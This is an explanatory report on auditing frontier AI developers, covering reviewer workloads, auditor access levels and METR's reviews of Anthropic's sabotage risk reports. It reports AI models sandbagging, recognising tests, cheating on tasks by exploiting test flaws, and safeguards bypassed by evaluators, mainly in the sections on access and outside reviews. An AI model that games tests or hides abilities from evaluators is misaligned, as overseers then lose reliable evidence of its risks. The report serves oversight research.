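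New systems: 40 × 120 = 4,800 hours

Material changes: 150 × 40 = 6,000 hours

Reviewers: (4,800 + 6,000) / 1,350 = 10,800 / 1,350 = 8

Changes already take up more than half of the time. Each additional 34 changes a year require another reviewer, so the headcount rises quickly when the bank updates its systems more often:

| Case | New systems | Material changes | Hours | Reviewers, rounded up |
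|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 150 | 10,800 | 8 |
| New systems double | 80 | 150 | 15,600 | 12 |
| Changes double | 40 | 300 | 16,800 | 13 |
| Changes quadruple | 40 | 600 | 28,800 | 22 |

The work also grows if the bank keeps launching systems at the same rate, because changes to the systems already in use need review too. A manager who budgets only for launches will miss this growth. Suppose the 150 changes come from 100 systems in use, an average of 1.5 each. If the bank adds 40 systems a year and retires none, it will have 260 systems in the fifth year and make 390 changes. Reviewing those changes and that year's 40 new systems will take 20,400 hours, or slightly more than 15 reviewers.

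Suppliers can add work that the bank did not choose. If 30 systems run on the same outside model and the supplier replaces it three times a year, the bank has 90 material changes to review. Reviewing them takes 3,600 hours a year, which is enough work for almost three reviewers.

If the bank doesn't hire more reviewers, the ones it has will probably spend less time on each change. Eight people reviewing 300 changes can spend 20 hours on each instead of 40. The bank could still report that it had reviewed every change, so the hours spent are worth recording as well as the number of reviews.

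Sorting changes by materiality is a better way to save time. If half of the 300 changes are minor enough for a 10-hour check, the bank needs 10 reviewers instead of 13. The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly, but the team that wants a change released has a reason to call it minor, so someone in the second line should confirm the classification.

Even the original eight reviewers have no spare time. If one is away for three months, the team loses about 340 hours, enough to review eight changes. The calculation also leaves out the first-line staff who run the tests and the internal auditors who check the reviewers.

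### The supply outside the organisation

Organisations that want outside help, or have to accept it, can turn to government institutes, specialist evaluators, and accounting or certification firms.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In a 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute described itself as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly two years' worth of its earlier budget. The institute also does research and advises ministers, so only part of its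 staff is available for testing models.

Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in a weaker position. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. In June, a congressional committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

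Government agencies that use AI need examiners too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside US agencies, but warns that they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes supplementing these units with oversight from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, and from the agencies' inspectors general. Both would need more technical staff.

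Specialist evaluators include METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend); and Irregular, a security company that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. These groups mostly examine models. Accounting and certification firms have nearly the opposite strengths. They know how to plan an audit, document evidence and report to a board, but Gomez and colleagues note that they may have less technical expertise than the developer's own staff. A full audit of a frontier developer would need both kinds of skill.

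Many companies sell AI assurance, but most of them sell it alongside other things. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK offer AI assurance goods or services, of which around 80 specialise in it.

Brundage and colleagues think that private auditors should do most of the auditing of frontier developers, with governments setting and enforcing the rules. Models change quickly, and examining them takes rare skills and sustained access to confidential material, which governments find hard to arrange. Dividing the work this way would also keep power over AI from concentrating in one institution. The US centre's example supports this last point, since a country that relied on it alone would have lost its source of published findings when the centre stopped publishing. Brundage and colleagues also reject a purely private system, which could produce audits for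 show.

### How many public auditors would be enough?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues tried to estimate the public capacity needed to audit AI by studying nine audit regimes in other fields. Eight were American and covered aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

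They rated each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain its risks are, how hard claims are to verify, how sensitive the evidence is, and how few companies dominate the market. They used simple stand-ins for some factors, such as pay for the rarity of an auditor's skills. Salary websites listed $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer and $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant.

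Public bodies were more involved in auditing where the risks were critical and the market was concentrated, as in aviation and nuclear security. Private firms did most of the work where auditors had to check many companies or products and each posed less risk. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, security audits and standard benchmark tests largely to private auditors under public supervision.

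A longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), scales the staff of seven US regimes to the American generative AI industry of 2024, which it puts at $25 billion:

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Share of technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
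| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

The aviation regulator, for example, has about 29 people on this work for every billion dollars of industry revenue. At that ratio, an industry with $25 billion in revenue would have about 725. From comparisons like this, Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditors if advanced AI remains concentrated and its risks prove critical.

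They also estimated the work from the bottom up. They expected that, if the risks prove critical, within one to three years each new model would need four kinds of intensive testing: attacks by experts, attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Each kind would take 10 to 100 people a month, for a total of 40 to 400 person-months per model. If six developers each released three such models a year, the 18 models would need 720 to 7,200 person-months, or 60 to 600 people working full time. Adding up the extremes exaggerates the range, but the middle is again in the hundreds.

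Neither estimate is precise, and Stein and colleagues call theirs rough. The nuclear row comes from dividing 40 people by a very small market, which the figures imply is worth less than $1 billion. The accounting row counts only two posts at the US securities regulator and leaves out the separate board that inspects audit firms. The study also did not measure whether better-staffed regimes catch more problems. The AI industry has grown well beyond $25 billion since 2024. At the aviation ratio, a $100 billion industry would need about 2,900 auditors, but the researchers doubt that the need for audits rises in proportion to revenue. The number of new models and material changes would probably be a better guide, as it was for the bank.

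The UK institute considers itself the largest of its kind, but its technical headcount is only at the bottom of the estimated range, and many of those staff do other work. The US has more of the leading developers but a much smaller institute.

### Should AI assurance become a profession?

Clients need a way to tell which examiners are competent, and established professions provide one through training, credentials and codes of conduct. Groves and colleagues asked their 15 interviewees whether AI assurance should do the same. Almost all favoured some certification of individuals or accreditation of firms. Credentials could keep out people without the necessary skills and give clients some basis for choosing. With agreed standards, both sides would also know in advance what evidence a requirement calls for, and examiners could more easily show that a finding is more than personal opinion.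 Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified practitioners who break professional norms.

Interviewees agreed less on what a certified person should know. They named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management, but doubted that anyone would have deep expertise in all three. They preferred teams of specialists who can explain their work to each other. One person's certificate is therefore weak evidence of whether a firm can handle a particular audit.

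The knowledge may also go out of date. One interviewee said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A syllabus general enough to survive such changes may be too vague to show that someone is competent. A general certificate may also create false confidence if its holder approves a financial or medical system without understanding the sector.

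Experienced practitioners may see no reason to get certified. If they don't, a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. Clients may also be no better at judging credentials than at judging auditors. An interviewee with an interest in certification admitted that some credentials "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which.

Interviewees disagreed about who should award the credentials, and many proposed their own organisations. Their support for certification is weak evidence, because the sample is small and several of them stand to gain from it. Their doubts are more persuasive, because they run against some interviewees' own interests.

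Several credentials already exist. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a course and certificate in AI governance, mainly for people who work inside organisations. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors provides training and codes of conduct. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms rather than one general qualification. One interviewee wanted the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, to oversee the firms.

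In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a certification or registration scheme. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Developing the code and framework first makes sense given the interviews, because an examining body cannot set a useful exam until practitioners agree on what competent work looks like.

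Credentials will have little effect without demand for the people who hold them. Interviewees expected regulation to create most of this demand, with some also coming from customers who prefer products that someone has checked. One interviewee pointed to Volvo, whose engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959. The company waived its patent rights and published crash-test evidence, other manufacturers adopted the design, and legislators later made belts compulsory. Groves and colleagues contrast this with Volkswagen, which also used test results to help sell its cars but fitted them with software that made their emissions look lower during official tests. US regulators had to expose the deception.

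## What must an auditor be able to see and test?

Volkswagen could cheat in its emissions tests because examiners measured the exhaust without inspecting the software. An auditor who sees only an AI model's answers can be misled in the same way. How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much of the model's inner workings they can inspect, how long they have, and which of the developer's records and staff they can consult.

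### Black-, grey- and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees part of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while working on an input. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compare what each allows:

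| Access before release | What an auditor can do | What an auditor can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test the public product after launch | How the product behaves with its filters on | What the model can do without them |
| Black-box | Query the model, sometimes with filters and refusals switched off | That a danger exists, if a test finds one | Whether a clean result means there is no danger |
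| Grey-box | Read probabilities and some activations, train the model on new examples | How likely a given answer is, and a firmer upper estimate of ability | Behaviour that only deeper changes to the model would reveal |
| White-box | Read and alter activations, retrain the model in any way | Whether hidden abilities or behaviours appear under direct manipulation | What the company's other models can do |

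Black-box tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but Barnett and Thiergart argued that they cannot show that it lacks one. Grey-box access, such as being able to read the probabilities the model gives to each word, helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful three-word reply to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities needs to check the reply only once. If the model gives the first word a probability of 0.1, the second 0.05 after the first, and the third 0.02 after those two, the whole reply has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This method works only for replies the evaluator thought to check, and a model can word a harmful answer in many ways.

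Evaluators with grey-box access may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may answer them after a little fine-tuning. The evaluator then has a better idea of what someone who stole the model could get out of it.

### What has changed since 2024

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on outputs alone. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which techniques they use. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If the trigger is a particular sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, so an evaluator who does not know the trigger will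 almost certainly never type it.

Later research has strengthened the argument. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, report that evaluators who modified the internals of openly available models found dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed.

Evaluators' access has improved less than the evidence that they need it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, or got that access early. The deepest arrangements they knew of included access to a model without its refusal training, some of the model's written reasoning, limited internal documents and one staff interview. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, in evaluations since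 GPT-5. Evaluators now have more material related to the models, but they still mostly can't examine the weights and activations.

The labels hide some of this variation. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues define them as grey-box, but also list them beside black-box access in their lowest level of assurance. A reader told only that an evaluator had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator read the model's reasoning.

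Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such descriptions clearer. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. They would use grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. Taken literally, that last condition would require white-box access for almost any evaluation used to decide whether to release a model.

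### When a model recognises the test

A clean test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the ability through further training. OpenAI reports that the model still answered 100 percent of questions correctly on two versions of the test and 99.6 percent on a third task. But in 52 percent of these samples, its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples showed such signs. An evaluator without access to the traces would have seen only the near-perfect scores.

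Tests can provide much less evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests for some harmful behaviour and finds none. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the behaviour's rate is 0.3 percent. But if the model suspects a test in 52 percent of runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 480 runs are informative, and the bound rises to 3/480, or about 0.6 percent. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, only 50 are informative, and the bound is 6 percent.

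Apollo's 52 percent is not a general rate, because the test drew attention to the consequences of scoring well. The true figure for that test could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The calculation also assumes that the runs in which the model did not suspect a test are otherwise typical. If a model suspects a test mainly when the stakes are high, those runs would give the evaluator evidence mostly about the least important cases.

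Apollo raised the concern that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown low rates of deception because it recognized the tests. Deeper access can partly address this problem. Fine-tuning can draw out an ability a model withheld, and researchers can look inside the model for patterns associated with lying or honesty. They can also compare the company's test transcripts with their own.

### Time and computing power

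Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The code also says developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

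In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try known ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues say this is usually too little time to design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators may lose some of that time to developers' low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. Some providers have switched to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling the evaluators.

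Longer testing also burdens the developer. Twenty business days is four weeks, about a quarter of the 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. If the developer keeps changing the model during those weeks, the evaluators may end up with thorough results for a version it never releases. Giving evaluators early access and then time to repeat key tests on the final version would reduce this problem, but would take more staff time on both sides.

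Evaluators need computing power as well as time. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger, and even 100 million were not enough to find the model's limit.

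Evaluators also need time to read what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Logs, records and interviews

An auditor cannot verify claims about what the company did by testing the model. If a developer says it tested the final version, fixed the problems it found and followed its release procedure, the auditor needs access to the company's records and staff to check each part.

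| Evidence | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Training logs and records of computing use | Which models exist, and whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Test logs and transcripts | Whether the company reported a typical result or its best one |
| Incident records | Which safeguards have already failed, and how staff responded |
| Release checklists, escalation messages and minutes | Who approved the release, what they knew and who objected |
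| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedure when a deadline is close |

Companies can share this evidence, including their own test results, in more or less useful forms. At the minimal level that Charnock and colleagues describe, the company only answers yes or no to a question about the results. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With more disclosure, the evaluator learns the method, sample size and margin of error. The evaluator needs full reports and transcripts to see whether a low score reflects a weak model, a poor test, or safeguards that an attacker might get around.

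Auditors also have to check the records against each other, because the company wrote all of them. An interview may reveal a meeting that left no minutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random and comparing private documents with public ones. They also suggest letting auditors sit in on meetings and follow a real decision from start to finish, which would make it harder for staff to present a tidier process than the one they use.

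### Why audit the whole company?

An audit can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines one part and treats it as representative of the whole.

An audit that examines only a developer's best-known product can be accurate and still badly mislead a reader who takes it as a verdict on the whole company. A developer typically has many models at once, including unfinished versions, early releases for partners, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Its public chatbot may pass every test while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that can change the company's own code.

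Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse to carry out a cyberattack when a user asks for one in a chat, but the same model may complete the attack one harmless-looking step at a time inside a program that breaks work into small steps and gives it tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model from doing damage. Testing the model alone can therefore make the risk look smaller or larger than it is.

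An auditor also needs to see the system's settings, because a developer can change how the system behaves without altering the model. The developer might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. An audit done before such a change did not test the system customers now use.

Poor security around a company's model weights can make an audit of its public service almost irrelevant. Even if the service is well guarded, someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

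For these reasons, they want the lead auditor to cover computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records can help reveal models that the developer has not mentioned. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its logs account for 8.5 million. Any hidden training could have used at most the missing 500,000 chip-days. If a frontier model takes 2 million chip-days to train, the developer could not have trained one in that time, but it could have substantially modified an existing model. This limit holds only if the auditor knows about every chip and can trust the logs, which is very hard to establish with current methods.

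The case for auditing the whole company is convincing, but an auditor with a fixed budget who adds governance, hardware and security must spend less time testing each model. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided its conclusions state what it left out and other audits cover the rest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. They estimated the dates in January 2026 and describe the costs as very uncertain.

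| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Private tests, limited simulated attacks, interviews about governance | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, unredacted safety cases, decision and incident records, staff across the company | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive simulated attacks, checks for sandbagging | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
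| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, power to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as staff make them | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027 |

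The levels support different conclusions. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor largely takes the company's word for everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. These checks would catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined, but could miss a hidden training run.

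An AAL-3 auditor should be able to detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training. AAL-4 is meant for readers who couldn't rely on an AAL-3 result because the stakes are very high and they think the company would take any chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as a US-China agreement on AI safety, in which each side would assume that the other might deceive it.

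The proposal would hold every frontier developer to at least AAL-1 for now and soon move the leading companies up to AAL-2. AAL-1 is a low minimum, and the proposal acknowledges that some other fields would not accept work at this level as an audit. The proposed dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look optimistic, since both levels need ways of proving that a company has left nothing out, and these barely exist at the scale of a frontier developer. No one has measured how many more problems an audit finds at each level, so the scale is currently more useful for describing how much an auditor saw than how likely the auditor is to be right.

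### Why developers limit access

Deeper access can expose trade secrets. A language model computes a score for each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary from an internal list of only a few thousand numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list, which is part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of reconstruction as a risk of grey-box access. With white-box access, an outsider might recover parts of the model itself.

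Access also creates security risks. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. Privacy law may restrict access to training data, and export controls may limit which foreign nationals can see technical details. The developer must also assign someone to supervise the evaluators, usually while it is preparing a release.

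Most of the proposed protections come from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that lets them examine parts of the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For more sensitive material, they can work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, with accounts that expire. In mergers, companies already let a "clean team" read confidential documents on condition that its members stay out of competitive decisions. An audit firm can also divide the work so that no one person sees everything.

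A newer technology, the secure enclave, might protect both developers and evaluators. It is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the tests. The tests need to stay private because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves, though Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

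Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably manage the risks. They add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often commission assessments that no law requires. That argument is weak, because companies that volunteer for a week of black-box testing have shown only that they consider that limited access worthwhile. The better evidence is that banks, drug manufacturers and nuclear plants routinely admit examiners to sensitive sites.

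### Redaction, safe harbours and AEF-1

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as accounting standards already allow. Otherwise a company could improve its report by withholding the worst evidence.

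Researchers who test products without a contract need protection because developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that a good safety test requires. A researcher who runs them may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Developers could also sue contracted auditors, who have far less money, over an unfavourable finding, so auditors may decline to examine the most dangerous systems.

The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose would protect people from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Anyone who stole data or misused a finding would lose the protection. Developers could promise this protection now, without waiting for a law. Legislators would have to word any legal version carefully, because broad protection for auditors and developers could leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

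AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations of frontier AI, recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and it bars payment that depends on the result. It also requires disclosure of who did the work, its scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

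As Charnock and colleagues point out, AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is enough. The disclosure rule is still useful in that case, because if a report states that the evaluators had five days, no reasoning traces and no right to publish without approval, readers can decide how much to rely on the findings.

### What developers propose

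The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the industry's view that outside assessment complements internal work in "appropriate contexts", with developers choosing when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Outsiders can confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Work of this last kind is first-party if the developer controls it.

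The Forum also makes a good case for deeper access, perhaps unintentionally. It reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how staff ran them or results that change with small differences in wording. Yet it warns that outsiders may be unable to replicate a test exactly if doing so would expose company secrets. They could not then repeat some of the tests that most need checking. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the wider problem at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

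OpenAI's playbook is more specific about what makes a test valid. Much of it concerns the harness, meaning the tools, memory and instructions a model works with. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may complete it in one that saves its progress. OpenAI calls such avoidable underperformance a measurement failure. It now advises evaluators on how to draw out a model's full ability, and asks them to include a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool.

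This advice should make tests more likely to find dangerous abilities, which gives it some credibility even though it comes from a developer. But it also makes evaluators depend on OpenAI to tell them how to get the most from its models, so they need enough time to try their own methods too. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts built a custom harness and found a single technique that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

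The two documents differ most on what the public should learn. The Forum mainly describes how developers and assessors can work together. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim, the version tested, the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating or for the model recognizing the test, subject to confidentiality. But OpenAI promises reasoning traces only "where they are needed", and its playbook doesn't offer white-box access or a minimum testing time. An evaluator who received a model six days before release could follow all its reporting advice and still have too little time to test the model properly.

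## What have outside reviews of frontier AI developers shown?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a wider assessment of how fast the company's research is speeding up. For the reviews, unlike the tests described so far, Anthropic wrote an argument that its models posed little risk, and METR read the confidential version, asked questions and published a critique. METR usually agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed the reasoning, and Anthropic rewrote parts of its reports in response.

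### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, contributes to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Opus 4 often fails at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, cannot reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

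METR began its review on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and Anthropic's evidence for deciding that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It then asked for more detail on five points, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

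One of these questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn not to write them down, and a clean trace is then weaker evidence that it has none. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company.

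METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, who had not seen the company's answers. It had noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that the answers matched what employees believed.

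Anthropic redacted technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ, and it marked each cut. METR had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the cuts justified. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment concerned the increase in computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had removed in those places. METR could not verify the computing estimates.

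METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad aims by habit, without reasoning about them in writing, so the absence of suspicious reasoning does not rule out such aims. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

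When METR announced the review, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

### Two reviews of the report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR its report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR also reviewed the 3 March version. METR published both reviews and recommends the first, because it covers the report as METR received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what the criticism changed.

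METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, no longer lists two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for good results, although such goals could also arise earlier in training. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Fixing these problems improved the argument but did not make the model safer.

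METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers settled points that the public cannot check. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking. METR became less concerned after Anthropic told it privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was reassuring, but they also made METR think it more likely that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors.

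Two major disagreements remained. METR expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, and had seen misbehaviour that made it doubt the tests caught everything. For example, while measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although its methods differed between the models.

METR also found very little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three of them had originally said this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

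Anthropic redacted five passages from its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic could also veto the review. It let METR publish, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

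METR tested some of Anthropic's controls directly that month. It reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's description of those systems would probably have missed them.

### A conclusion without adequate evidence

In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models that automate research, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. Anthropic supplied further non-public material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR reused some information from its previous review. METR had no specific redactions to comment on.

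METR decided that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR then wrote an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to publish.

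METR agreed with the conclusion Anthropic reached in February, but its most important finding was that Anthropic's evidence could not establish that conclusion. If METR is right, the same reasoning could fail with a more capable model.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two sections of the report and had very different levels of access for each.

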